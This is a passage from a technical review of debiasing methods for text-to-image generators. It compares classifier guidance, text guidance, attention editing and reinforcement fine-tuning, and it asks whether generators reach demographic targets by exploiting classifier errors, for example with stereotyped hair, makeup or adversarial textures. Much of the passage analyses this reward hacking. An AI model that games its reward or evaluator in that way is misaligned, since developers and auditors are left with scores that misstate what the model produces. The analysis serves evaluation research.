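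The paper also claims success with three age groups and four race categories, but the printed table repeats results from a different experiment, so it can't support the claim.

### What stronger guidance does

Guidance provides less opportunity for reward hacking than fine-tuning, which can update the generator thousands of times, with each update building on the previous ones. A guided sampler starts again from noise for each batch and has about 50 steps to change the predictor's output. Developers can also switch guidance off and get the original generator back. However, the predictor has the same weaknesses in every batch, so the same exploit can recur even though the generator's weights don't change.

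The strength of the guidance determines how far it pushes each image. Parihar and colleagues found that increasing it improved the balance but worsened FID, and they chose γ = 1,500 as a compromise. d'Audiffret and colleagues tested their own method, *Debias Anything*, in more detail. It builds its classifier from pairs of sentences such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". On the small CelebA portraits, increasing the strength tenfold brought the gender split from 2 percentage points off even to 0.1, but raised FID from 6.3 to 8.1. For glasses, tripling the strength raised their share from 27% to 39% but nearly doubled FID, from 11.6 to 21.2.

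Steering towards glasses also changed the gender balance, probably because the generator associates glasses with one gender more than the other. Without guidance, the portraits were 7 percentage points away from an even split between men and women. At the highest guidance strength, they were 24 points away.

In six sample portraits, gender guidance turned three women into men, but it also made every face frontal and centred. When d'Audiffret and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion through its middle block alone, which is also where *Balancing Act* gets its features, attempts to add glasses tended to produce a bright mask on the lower face in the images. The mask presumably raised the predicted score for glasses without depicting them.

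None of this shows how often guidance makes a demographic classifier mislabel faces, because FID can't identify the textures that cause these errors and both teams measured balance with classifiers. Comparing the classifier's labels with human labels for faces generated at several guidance strengths would show whether the error rate rises with strength, as the formula suggests it could.

### Steering with words

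A generator that accepts prompts can be its own guide. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, add a term to the usual noise estimate:

ε̄ = ε(xₜ) + s · (ε(xₜ, prompt) − ε(xₜ)) + g

The first two terms are standard text guidance, which compares the estimates with and without the prompt and multiplies the difference by s. The fairness term g works similarly, using extra descriptions. For each image, it steers either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse, chosen at random with equal probability.

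No demographic classifier supplies a gradient during sampling, so sampling can't exploit a classifier's errors. Friedrich and colleagues used FairFace only to measure the results, on 250 images for each of more than 150 occupations. They counted 46% to 54% women as fair. The median occupation fell within this range, both among occupations whose images had originally shown mostly men and among those whose images had shown mostly women. Some occupations remained outside it, but with 250 images each, chance alone would put nearly one in five there even if every image were equally likely to show a woman or a man.

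Text guidance, like text-encoder training, can still add stereotyped cues. When Friedrich and colleagues steered the prompt "a photo of a woman" towards FairFace's race categories, the faces changed in hair colour and style, lip colour, and the shape of the nose, cheeks and chin.

The two guidance terms also compete. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) found that as text guidance gets stronger, it outweighs the fairness term and the share of women drifts from the target. *FairGen* (2025) also mixes an attribute direction into the noise estimate, and a second module chooses the direction that brings the set of images closer to the target.

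### Aiming at a distribution directly

Razafindralambo and colleagues return to classifiers but change what the guidance aims for. They start from Jeffrey's rule, a generalisation of Bayes's rule from the philosophy of science:

p*(x) = p(x) · Σᵧ p(y | x) · ρ(y)

where y is a category and ρ(y) is its target share divided by its current share. If 68% of the people are women and the target is half, ρ is 0.74 for women and 1.56 for men. A face that the classifier is sure is male becomes 1.56 times as likely, and one that it is sure is female becomes 0.74 times as likely.

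The rule therefore never favors one face over another by more than a factor of 2.1, however certain the classifier is, so exaggerated features gain little. It also keeps the distribution of images within each category the same. There would be more men, but they would look like the men the generator already produced. This protects against new stereotypes but preserves any that the generator already has. In practice, the sampler follows the rule only approximately because it relies on the estimated picture x̂₀, and any strength other than 1 departs from the rule.

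In their other experiment, Razafindralambo and colleagues guided a generator towards the features of its training images in Inception, the network that FID uses to compare images. FID fell substantially on two collections, one of which contained faces, "without clear changes in generated images". The experiment didn't involve demographics, but it shows that guidance can greatly improve a network-based score while the pictures look much the same.

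Luan and colleagues take another approach and charge for every push. They choose the pushes u for a whole batch by minimizing

D(p̂, p*) + (ρ/2) · ∫ ‖u‖² dt

where D is the distance between the batch's proportions and the target, and the integral adds up the size of the pushes over the sampling process. In this formula, ρ is a fixed weight on that effort. Because the method takes the whole process into account, it doesn't need the blurred estimate of the finished picture. The penalty should keep images close to what the generator would have produced anyway. But like the image-preserving loss in direct fine-tuning, it favors the smallest change that satisfies the classifier, which may be an adversarial one.

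## Stereotyped hair, makeup and skin in the resulting images

Fine-tuning and guidance can both reward stereotyped cues, but hardly anyone has checked whether the resulting images contain more of them. None of the main fairness-reward experiments measured how often long hair, makeup or beards appeared before and after training. The only evidence is a few pictures from classifier-trained models and some measurements on generators that had no fairness reward.

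| Cue | Source | Kind of evidence | Reward from a demographic classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair and makeup on women | None | Prediction from how classifiers work | – |
| Women's hairstyles and lipstick on men | Shen and colleagues | A handful of pictures | Yes |
| Moustache on a man | d'Audiffret and colleagues | One of six sample portraits | No, guidance from text |
| Darker skin | The experiment with Pinterest captions | Measurement, with skin tone as the target | Yes |
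| Hair colour and style, by race | *Fair Diffusion* | Sample pictures | No |
| Hair texture, by race | None | – | – |
| Beards and traditional dress, by race | AlDahoul and colleagues | A small random sample | No, original generator |

### Hair, makeup and facial hair

A direct test would count these cues in images from the original and the fine-tuned generator, and CelebA's labels could serve as a checklist. *CAT* (2022), a paper on fairer attribute classifiers, sorts the 39 labels other than "Male" into groups. It lists heavy makeup, lipstick, earrings and rosy cheeks as feminine, and goatees, moustaches, sideburns and neckties as masculine. None of the 39 labels records hair length, so the checklist would miss the cue with the best evidence that it affects gender classifiers.

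People can also do the counting, as they did when Zhang and colleagues compared the clothing of men and women in generated images. They found that CLIP was poor at detecting clothing items when they compared each picture with a word such as "dress", so they trained a separate detector for each item. But they studied only generators that had not been fine-tuned for fairness.

In the pictures from Shen and colleagues, the hairstyles and lipstick appeared on people who looked male, which isn't the expected stereotype. We can't tell from the pictures whether the women in the fine-tuned model's images had longer hair or more makeup than before.

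The moustache is also weak evidence. D'Audiffret and colleagues mention no facial hair on the three people whom gender guidance turned from women into men. One of the men gained a moustache only after the team added a second guidance term that pushes images towards rarer features. The moustache therefore came from an attempt to increase variety, and the change of gender apparently didn't need it.

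### Skin tone and hair texture

The Pinterest experiment rewarded variety in skin tone, so darker skin was the intended result and is not in itself a hack. Testing whether a reward for race darkens skin would require comparing images of people of the same perceived race from before and after training.

That comparison matters because unmodified generators already link race to a narrow range of skin tones. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) measured skin colour in images of people with stigmatized identities. In images for prompts about ethnicity, skin tone often varied by little more than the smallest difference people can see. From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the later Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), skin became 13.5% darker on average across all the stigmatized identities, and 21.4% darker for the racial and ethnic ones.

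If a fairness reward makes such a generator depict more people from one of these groups, many of them will probably have almost the same skin tone. The share of dark-skinned people in the images would then rise even if training did not change how the generator depicts each group.

No one seems to have measured hair texture. CelebA's labels include straight and wavy hair but not tightly curled hair or braids, so a detector trained on them would be little help in checking whether Black people in the images all have the same hair.

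### Racial homogenization

AlDahoul and colleagues claim that SDXL shows nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional attire, but they describe the random sample behind this claim as very small. They then generated a larger sample of 1,000 images for each race to measure racial homogenization, their term for depicting people of one race as too similar to each other. They used their race classifier to convert each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and calculated each image's average cosine similarity to all the others of the same race.

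The faces of Middle Eastern people were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and those of White people were the least alike. This is better evidence of sameness than the small sample, but it doesn't identify which features the faces share. The embeddings come from a network trained to recognise race, so they may miss some differences that viewers would notice.

To reduce the sameness, AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a varied collection of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. The collection has no race labels, so they used their classifier to add them. The resulting model, SDXL-Div, lowered the average similarity from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino people. Its sample images show men with different amounts of facial hair and women with and without headcovers. They did not use the classifier to reward the generator's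 output.

AlDahoul and colleagues developed another model, SDXL-Inc, to balance the proportions of groups. It has 12 adapters, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and picks one at random for each image. For "a photo of a person", SDXL produced 47% White and 3% Asian people, while SDXL-Inc produced almost equal shares of all six races. But each adapter was trained on pictures that SDXL generated of people of that race and gender. If the pictures of Middle Eastern men show only men with beards, the adapter for that group will probably produce only bearded men. A generator can therefore meet a racial target and still homogenize each group, even without a classifier reward.

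Homogenized images can also affect what people believe. In a survey experiment, participants looked at six images of Middle Eastern men, then estimated what share of Middle Eastern men have beards. Some saw only bearded men, generated by SDXL, while others saw men with varying facial hair, from SDXL-Div. Participants who saw only bearded men gave more biased estimates than 135 people who saw no images, and those who saw the varied set gave less biased ones. A similar experiment with women's headcovers gave the same result.

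### Changes outside the face

The best measurements of collateral change come from Park and colleagues, who included the fine-tuned model of Shen and colleagues in their comparison. They generated 160 images for each of 36 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and each debiasing method, using the same starting noise. They used CLIP to assign gender or race and calculated a deviation ratio,

DR = maxₐ |Nₐ/N − 1/K| / (1 − 1/K)

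where Nₐ is the number of images in group a, N is the total, and K is the number of groups. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when every image falls into one group. To measure changes in the background, they masked out the person in the original image and compared the rest with the new image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference in colour values, which run from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. A PSNR of 22.6 corresponds to a typical difference of about 19 per colour value, and a PSNR of 32.5 to about 6.

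| Method | Gender DR | Background PSNR (gender) | Race DR | Background PSNR (race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59 | 21.1 | 0.64 | 21.5 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.34 | 21.0 | 0.27 | 21.6 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.48 | 22.6 | 0.29 | 19.0 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 17.2 | 0.16 | 16.9 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06 | 32.5 | 0.04 | 30.9 |

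The table doesn't show that classifier rewards generally cause more collateral change than other methods. For gender, the fine-tuned model changed the background less than three of the four other methods did. For race, the fine-tuned model reached about the same balance as Unified Concept Editing, which uses no classifier reward, but it changed the background more. Interpret Diffusion, which adds learned directions to the U-Net's internal features, changed the background most for both attributes.

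Fine-tuning also had little effect on pictures without people. Park and colleagues generated images for 14,926 captions of scenes with nobody in them and used FID to measure their distance from the original model's images. The distance was 1.9 for the model fine-tuned for gender and 4.1 for the one fine-tuned for race. With Unified Concept Editing, the distances were 11.7 for gender and 5.2 for race.

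PSNR measures how much an image changes but not what the change means. Moving a wall slightly to the left may lower the score more than making the house look run-down. Park and colleagues report that some racial groups appeared with poorer or more dilapidated homes in the pictures of the "successful man" and his house. That would be a serious stereotype, but they support the claim with selected pictures and no count.

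The score may also partly reflect hair. The mask covers the person in the original image, so if a man becomes a woman with longer hair, any hair outside his outline counts as a change in the background. Park and colleagues did not measure this effect.

Not everyone finds such side effects. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents pictures of CEOs, firefighters and nurses in which its method changed age, race or gender but kept the clothing, background and pose. These pictures were also selected, so they show that a change without side effects is possible but not how often it happens.

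### Entanglement-Free Attention

Park and colleagues' own method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), kept the background much closer to the original and balanced the groups best. It works in the generator's cross-attention layers, where each patch of the image draws on the words of the prompt. In the standard calculation,

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q comes from the image patches, and K and V come from the words. The scores QKᵀ/√d, where d is the length of the vectors, determine how much each word affects each patch. EFA adds the words for a chosen attribute, such as "a female person":

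softmax([QKᵀ/√d, AP(z)]) · [V, Vₐ]

Vₐ holds the vectors for the added words. AP is a small network that takes the noisy image z as input and determines where these words should take effect and how strongly.

To train AP, Park and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 2,000 images for each attribute. Training covers two situations:

1. The image and the prompt both show the wanted attribute, for example a woman and "a female person". A penalty pushes the added attention towards zero, since nothing needs to change.
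2. The image shows a woman, but the prompt asks for a man. AP has to help the generator reconstruct the woman in spite of the prompt. The reconstruction loss counts only the part of the image with the person, and a penalty discourages added attention anywhere else.

For each image, EFA picks an attribute at random with equal probability. It uses no demographic classifier in training or generation, so there is no classifier score to exploit. Removing the person masks lowered background PSNR for gender from 32.5 to 29.3, which is still far above the other methods, so the masks explain only part of EFA's advantage.

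EFA protects the background but not the variety of people. Its training images of women come from Stable Diffusion's response to "a female person", and the method can copy whatever hair and makeup the generator gives them. The background score leaves out most of the person. Park and colleagues also used DINO to compare whole images, and EFA's images stayed close to the originals (a similarity of 0.916 for gender, against 0.814 for fine-tuning). This suggests EFA kept most clothing and objects, but a similarity score doesn't show whether the new women all have the same hairstyle.

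Collateral changes occur partly because generators link objects to gender. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) used the same starting noise to generate images from captions that differed only in the word "person", "woman" or "man". Objects named in the caption appeared at similar rates, but the surrounding objects and the layout changed with the gender. A debiasing method that moves the prompt towards "woman" is therefore likely to change some of the surroundings too.

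### Rewards for what people prefer

Rewards with no demographic target can also change a person's appearance. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested preference models, which predict how much people will like an image. They left the generators' weights unchanged and adjusted the starting noise to raise the predicted score. When they used ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White after the adjustment. With PickScore, the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

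*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) examined which facial features are associated with reward model scores. The researchers edited 100 celebrity portraits, varying CelebA's 40 attributes one at a time, and measured how the score changed with the strength of the edit. PickScore's ratings correlated with attractiveness (0.64), youth (0.56) and lipstick (0.51). They also found that generators tuned to human preferences produced younger and more feminine faces.

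These experiments are a warning about optimising a network's score, but they are not evidence that demographic classifiers have the same effect. A preference model can favor lipstick in every picture, whereas a fairness reward has to produce both genders in the chosen proportions. The two could interact if developers combined them. The classifier would ensure that half the people were women, and the preference score might make those women younger and more heavily made up. (This is an inference, and neither study tested the combination.)

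### The objection that appearance is all there is

One objection to calling these cues reward hacking is that a generated person has no gender or race beyond what the picture shows. The generator can only depict a woman instead of a man by changing visible features, so longer hair would be part of the task.

The classifiers' training labels support this view. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that CelebA's gender labels reflect appearance, not biological sex or gender identity, so a classifier that responds to appearance is working as trained. Shen and colleagues likewise call some visual changes "essential" for representing minority groups, which they say is why the methods that kept images closest to the originals reduced bias less.

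Park and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. They strengthened Concept Algebra by giving it the phrases "female person" and "male person" as explicit targets. The deviation ratio for gender fell from 0.59 to 0.02 and background PSNR fell from 21.1 to 19.2, so better balance came with larger background changes, as the explanation predicts. But EFA reached nearly the same balance while changing the background much less, so most of Concept Algebra's background changes were unnecessary.

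The objection is also much weaker for a set of pictures than for a single one. One portrait of a long-haired woman wearing lipstick is fine, but fairness concerns the whole set, including the variety within each group. If every woman in the set has long hair and lipstick, the developers have their 50% women but not the varied set of people they wanted.

A cue such as hair or makeup can be a legitimate part of a picture and still help the generator hack the reward. Three signs would suggest hacking: viewers disagree with the classifier's label, variety within a group shrinks, or unrelated attributes change.

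The clearest sign of reward hacking is a classifier label that disagrees with what viewers see. This holds even if appearance is all that matters, because a face that people see as a man's does not become a woman's when a classifier labels it female. But viewers can disagree with each other, especially about people with a mixture of masculine and feminine features. A female label is therefore much stronger evidence of hacking on a face that nine in ten people see as male than on one that divides them evenly.

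Loss of variety needs a comparison with the original model. Suppose that the original generator shows 20 women in 100 images, and that 16 of them, or 80%, have long hair. After training, it shows 50 women. If 40 of them have long hair, the share is still 80%, and the generator is simply producing the same kinds of women more often. If 48 do, the share has risen to 96%, and training has made short-haired women rarer within the group. (These numbers are invented. In practice, images for "a female senator" could provide a larger sample of the original model's women.)

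Classifier errors give a reason to expect such a loss. IBM's Watson recognised 92% of long-haired dark-skinned women as women, but only 75% of short-haired ones. In a batch where Chen and colleagues' reward is +1.39 for "female" and −1.39 for "male", these rates would give images of long-haired women an average reward of 1.17 and images of short-haired women 0.70. Training would therefore reinforce the long-haired images more strongly, even if every viewer saw both groups as women. The calculation combines two unrelated systems, so it shows only how the effect could arise.

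Evidence from images of objects suggests that better balance between groups can come with less variety within them. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) examined how image models design objects, such as cars and laptops, for people of different demographic groups. Prompting for less biased designs reduced the differences between groups, but in GPT Image-1 and Qwen the designs converged on new defaults. Flux.2 Pro improved both balance between groups and variety within them, so the loss of variety was avoidable. The study did not test faces or classifier rewards.

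Images can become less varied without becoming more stereotyped. The guided portraits of d'Audiffret and colleagues vary less in pose because they show frontal faces, but looking straight at the camera is not a stereotype of men or women. A general similarity score might not distinguish this from a loss of variety in hairstyles, so counts of individual cues are needed.

Changes in other attributes are the hardest sign to interpret, because some of them are part of the intended change. If a bearded man becomes a woman, for example, the beard will usually disappear. Wu and colleagues note that an association between women and dresses may be harmless, while one between women and kitchens may not be. A poorer house or a younger face is easier to judge, since neither is needed to change someone's race or gender. Even then, the change can be attributed to the classifier reward only if the reward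 made it larger.

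## Telling real balance from a satisfied classifier

Very different sets of pictures can get the same fairness score. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of the women in a generator's pictures "female", but also 20% of the men. If it labels 50% of all the people "female", only 40% are women, because 0.95 × 40% + 0.20 × 60% = 50%. If training raises the share of mislabeled men to 35% and the classifier still labels 50% of the people "female", only 25% are women.

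Suppose also that the generator showed 25% women before training. The classifier would have reported 39% at that point, so developers would see a rise from 39% to 50%, although the share of women had not changed at all. (The numbers are invented.)

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Developers who know the error rates can work backwards from the measured share m. With s and f again standing for the shares of women and men labeled female, the true share is

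q = (m − f) / (s − f)

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this correction on generators that had not been trained against a classifier. They generated about 9,000 faces with each of the portrait generators StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 with Stable Diffusion. Four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labeled each image, and the researchers used the majority label. They discarded the 1% to 3% of images that the workers found unidentifiable.

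By these labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. A classifier that correctly identified 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men estimated the share of women at 61.0%. A weaker classifier, which correctly identified 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, estimated it at 53.2%, so a generator that produced almost two women for every man looked nearly balanced. The correction raised the better classifier's estimate to 63.8%.

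Teo and colleagues warn that such errors cast doubt on published improvements. The reported relative improvement from one debiasing method was 2.35%, less than the smallest relative error in their tests of the portrait generators, 4.98%. But these errors affect a comparison between two generators less than this suggests. If s and f are the same for both, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f), which is close to 1 for a good classifier. In their own re-evaluation of that method, the measured share of the majority gender fell from 72.7% to 68.0%, and the corrected share fell from 73.8% to 69.0%. The correction raised the shares before and after debiasing by about one percentage point each, so it barely changed the improvement.

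*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of how emotion words in prompts change the people in generated pictures, relies on the same reasoning. It compares sets of faces classified by FairFace and checks that the classifier's errors are similar across sets. FairFace identified gender correctly in 97% to 100% of the faces for each of six emotions, and it recognised 70% to 80% of the White people as White.

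### Why an old correction fails after fine-tuning

A generator can raise its fairness reward by changing the classifier's error rates. In the opening example, developers who correct the final 50% with the old error rate of 20% get an estimate of 40% women, when the true share is 25%. Their estimate is too high because the old rate doesn't include the errors that training added.

Teo and colleagues measured the classifiers' error rates on real photographs and found mostly similar rates on generated faces. For StyleGAN2, the better classifier's accuracy was 94.0% on women and 98.4% on men, almost the same as on photographs. For StyleSwin, the share of mislabeled men doubled from 1.7% on photographs to 3.4%. Neither generator had been trained on the classifier's output, so these results don't show how stable the error rates would be after such training.

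They also tried an existing correction that assumes "label shift", meaning that the proportions of the groups change but the kind of pictures within each group stays the same. It reduced the relative error for StyleGAN2 only from 4.98% to 3.38%. A generator that exploits its classifier violates this assumption because it changes what the men look like without changing the proportions.

Building the correction into the reward would not help either. With the old error rates, a corrected share of 50% corresponds to a measured share of 57.5%. A generator whose images are 25% women can still reach that figure if the classifier comes to mislabel 45% of the men.

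Confidence intervals don't account for the classifier's labeling errors. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define an audit to find the largest gap from the target across several strengths of text guidance. With five strengths and 1,000 images at each, their formula gives a 95% interval of about five percentage points on either side. That interval reflects only the limited number of images, so it would be just as narrow if the classifier mislabeled a third of the men.

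Developers therefore need the error rates on the fine-tuned model's own images, which takes human labels. Most research teams use other automatic evaluators instead.

### MultiMaxPO and its three evaluators

Onoda and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with MultiMaxPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores sets of images. They used three evaluators, only one of which had supplied the reward.

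The reward comes from CLIP, which compares each image with written descriptions of five race categories (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino) and converts the similarities into probabilities. It does the same for two genders, and multiplying the two sets gives probabilities for the ten combinations. The team chose CLIP because training images are generated in only 10 denoising steps, and face detectors may find no face in such rough images.

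For a set of k images, the score is

G = Σ_d maxᵢ r_d(xᵢ)

where r_d(xᵢ) is the probability of category d for image xᵢ. Each category contributes the highest probability that any image in the set received for it. An image earns credit for a category only by the margin with which it beats the others. If the best image for "Indian" scores 0.8 and the second best 0.3, the first earns 0.5 and the second earns nothing. In practice, the method generates 16 images per prompt and averages the credit over smaller sets, with k equal to the number of categories.

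This rule gives the largest reward for increasing the share of rare groups. If every image had one definite label, the expected score would be the sum over categories of 1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ, where q_d is the share of category d. The score would then rise with each share at a rate of k(1 − q_d)ᵏ⁻¹. With five categories and k = 5, that rate is 4.4 for a group at 3% and 0.17 for a group at 57%.

The rule may also favor stereotypes, since the image with the highest probability for a category is the one that best matches CLIP's representation of it. One of the eight descriptions for "Black" is "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person", and one for "White" mentions light skin. Darker skin could therefore raise the reward directly. This is an inference from the reward's design, as the team did not measure skin tone.

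They compared MultiMaxPO with two other reinforcement learning baselines that used the same CLIP scores. One counts labels in the manner of Fair-GRPO, and the other scores each image alone. They also ran two methods that adjust generation without training, FairImagen and Weak Guidance. Each method produced 16 images for each of 200 occupation prompts that the training had not used. The Fairness Score is

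F = 1 − Σ_d |p_d − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

where p_d is the share of category d over all the prompts together and D is the number of categories. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone falls into one category.

CLIP scored the results, as did two evaluators not used in training: FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model (VLM) that answered yes-or-no questions about each picture. The table gives the scores for race and the gaps between CLIP's scores and those of the other two.

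| Method | CLIP | VLM | FairFace | CLIP − VLM | CLIP − FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.137 | −0.071 |
| FairImagen | 0.446 | 0.320 | 0.516 | 0.126 | −0.070 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.738 | 0.001 | −0.125 |
| Single-image reward | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.165 | −0.071 |
| Count-based reward | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.094 | −0.082 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.015 | −0.112 |

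If training had mainly exploited errors specific to CLIP, CLIP's score would have risen more than the others. With MultiMaxPO, CLIP's score rose by 0.24, the VLM's by 0.36 and FairFace's by 0.28. The count-based reward produced smaller gains, and CLIP's was again the smallest (0.06, compared with 0.10 for the VLM and 0.07 for FairFace). Only the single-image reward raised CLIP's score without raising the VLM's, and that gain was tiny.

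CLIP's smaller gain is weaker evidence against reward hacking than it appears, because CLIP often mislabels White people as Latino, as it did in 212 of 500 test photographs of White people. It therefore underestimates how many of the original pictures show White people, which leaves less improvement for it to measure. CLIP measured the smallest gain even for Weak Guidance, which never trained on CLIP's scores. Still, two outside evaluators measured large gains, so tricks that work only on CLIP can't explain most of the improvement.

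The results are similar for the ten combinations of race and gender. MultiMaxPO's score rose by 0.23 with CLIP, 0.36 with the VLM and 0.22 with FairFace, while the count-based reward's score rose by 0.05, 0.12 and 0.06, respectively.

The scores diverged in one experiment. When Onoda and colleagues increased the set size k from 5 to 13, the score from CLIP, the training judge, rose from 0.664 to 0.703, but the VLM's fell from 0.642 to 0.629 and FairFace's from 0.773 to 0.759. Each setting had a single run, and the two declines are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Still, the training score kept improving after the outside scores had stopped, as would happen with over-optimisation. The team kept k at 5 instead of choosing the value with the highest reward.

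The outside evaluators' scores also showed that training could make gender balance worse. On gender alone, the original model was already almost balanced over the 200 occupations taken together, with a VLM score of 0.994. Training with the count-based reward lowered this to 0.756, and the other two evaluators' scores also fell. Results from a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, suggest why. It produced 91% women for a sample of the training prompts, which described a person without naming a job, but 65% men for the occupations. Training for more men on the training prompts also made the occupation images more male. CLIP and FairFace agreed on the gender of about 98% of the FLUX.1-dev images, so a misled classifier was not the cause.

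Pooling all the prompts hides imbalances that cancel out between occupations, whichever evaluator does the labeling. With FairFace's labels, MultiMaxPO produced all five races in the 16 images for 19% of the occupations, compared with 9% for the original model. A generator with an equal chance of producing each race would do so for 86%. Many occupations therefore remained skewed, even though the pooled score was 0.771.

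FairFace's score also leaves out images without a detectable face. Their share rose from 4.4% in the original model to 10.7% with the single-image reward, but fell to 1.4% with MultiMaxPO, so missing faces don't explain MultiMaxPO's gain.

### What agreement between evaluators can hide

A second classifier exposes a trick only if the trick doesn't fool it too. Suppose the opening example had a second classifier with the same initial error rates as the first. If the generator misleads the first with a texture that doesn't affect the second, the second still labels 39% of the images female after training, and the gap of 11 percentage points reveals the problem. If the generator instead gives men long hair and both classifiers respond to long hair, both label 50% of the images female, so no gap appears.

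Shared training data makes it more likely that a generator will satisfy the evaluation classifier without producing real balance. Onoda and colleagues chose the descriptions for their CLIP reward by testing them on labeled FairFace photographs, then evaluated the results with the FairFace classifier, which was trained on the same collection. The reward and the evaluator are different networks, but FairFace labels influenced both. The same doubt applies to the separate evaluation classifiers of Shen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used one classifier for both reward and evaluation.

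*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in image generators, shows why evaluators tend to end up trained on the same data. Ten annotators labeled 1,000 generated images, and the team compared several models' labels with theirs. InternVL, a vision-language model, got 74.3% of the race labels right before fine-tuning on FairFace images and 98.6% after. The fine-tuning made it a much better evaluator for most purposes, but a less independent one for a generator whose reward came from a FairFace classifier.

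Classifiers can also share a weakness without an obvious common source. In the lookism study, both InsightFace and DeepFace missed most of the "unhappy" women. If a generator learned to make women smile to score better with InsightFace, it would probably also score better with DeepFace, so an audit with DeepFace would confirm the result.

How much evaluators agree depends heavily on the images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace on images from prompts that specified a demographic. Every pair of classifiers had a Cohen's kappa between 0.85 and 1.00, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On images from the neutral occupation prompts in the MultiMaxPO experiment, the kappa for race between pairs of evaluators was only 0.37 to 0.45 with the original model and 0.49 to 0.56 after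 training.

The categories differ between the two studies, which accounts for some of this. But a prompt that names a race probably also produces typical-looking faces, whose hair, skin and features all fit the same label, and these are easy for any classifier to label. Agreement could rise after training because the faces have become more stereotyped. It could also rise because the groups are more balanced, since kappa tends to be lower when one category dominates. The figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

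Onoda and colleagues recalculated their score using only the images on which all three evaluators agreed, and the gain was even larger, from 0.284 to 0.695. Disputed faces therefore don't explain the improvement, but stereotyped faces still could, because all three evaluators would agree on them. The filter also removes most of the images that FairFace labeled Indian or Latino, since the evaluators agreed on only 14% to 26% of them.

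### Asking people

Human labels can show whether a classifier and its evaluators are making the same mistake. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful template for such a test, although it uses no classifier reward. The method picks a group at random for each image and adds a precomputed direction for that group to the generator's cross-attention layers.

Two annotators labeled 600 images, half of them debiased, from the generators SDXL and SANA. They did not know which images were debiased or what the classifier had predicted, and they could mark an image as uncertain. They agreed almost perfectly on gender, but on race, which had five categories, they agreed on about 80% of the images. Even a perfect evaluator would therefore sometimes disagree with any one person about race.

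CLIP matched the annotators on 97% to 100% of the gender labels but only 48% to 55% of the race labels. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, matched one annotator on about 95% of the race labels and the other on 83% to 86%. The team therefore used GPT-4o to label a larger set of about 1,600 images for each generator and attribute. Of the faces that GPT-4o labeled White, CLIP gave the same label to 26% of those from SDXL and 5% of those from SANA.

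These errors made the debiasing look less effective than it was. For race on SDXL, the average distance from an even split fell by 35% according to CLIP, 65% according to GPT-4o and 67% according to the annotators. In the human labels, the share of White people dropped from 68% to 16%. So classifier errors don't always exaggerate a method's success, particularly when the method wasn't rewarded for exploiting them.

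The gender results show how hard it is to interpret a small human sample. The share of women fell from 42% to 39% on SDXL and from 36% to 24% on SANA according to human labels, moving further from the 50% target, while CLIP and GPT-4o labels both showed a clear improvement. People and classifiers agreed on nearly every face, so mislabeling can't explain the conflict. The human figures combine eight occupations, so an occupation with too many women can offset one with too few, whereas the classifier figures appear to average each occupation's own distance from the target. Each human percentage also covers only 50 images, so even the drop from 36% to 24% could be chance.

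When a generator has trained against a classifier, raters can focus on pairs of images, made from the same starting noise, in which the classifier's label switched from "male" to "female". In the opening example, at least 110 of every 1,000 images would switch, and people would see a man in nearly all of them, whereas they would see mostly women if the change were real. Several raters who did not know which model made each picture could therefore measure how often the mismatches that Shen and colleagues' lead author noticed occur. Onoda and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

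A vision-language model used in place of these raters needs to be checked on the kind of question it has to answer. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) compared human ratings of stereotyping with those of two such models. For race, gender, profession and age, the correlation was 0.84 with either model, but for the remaining categories it was only 0.51 and 0.60 for the two models. Even in the easier categories, the models sometimes made the same mistake. Both gave a rating of 4.00 to a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, while the human average was 0.42, so checking the models against each other would not have caught the error.

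### Measuring variety within a group

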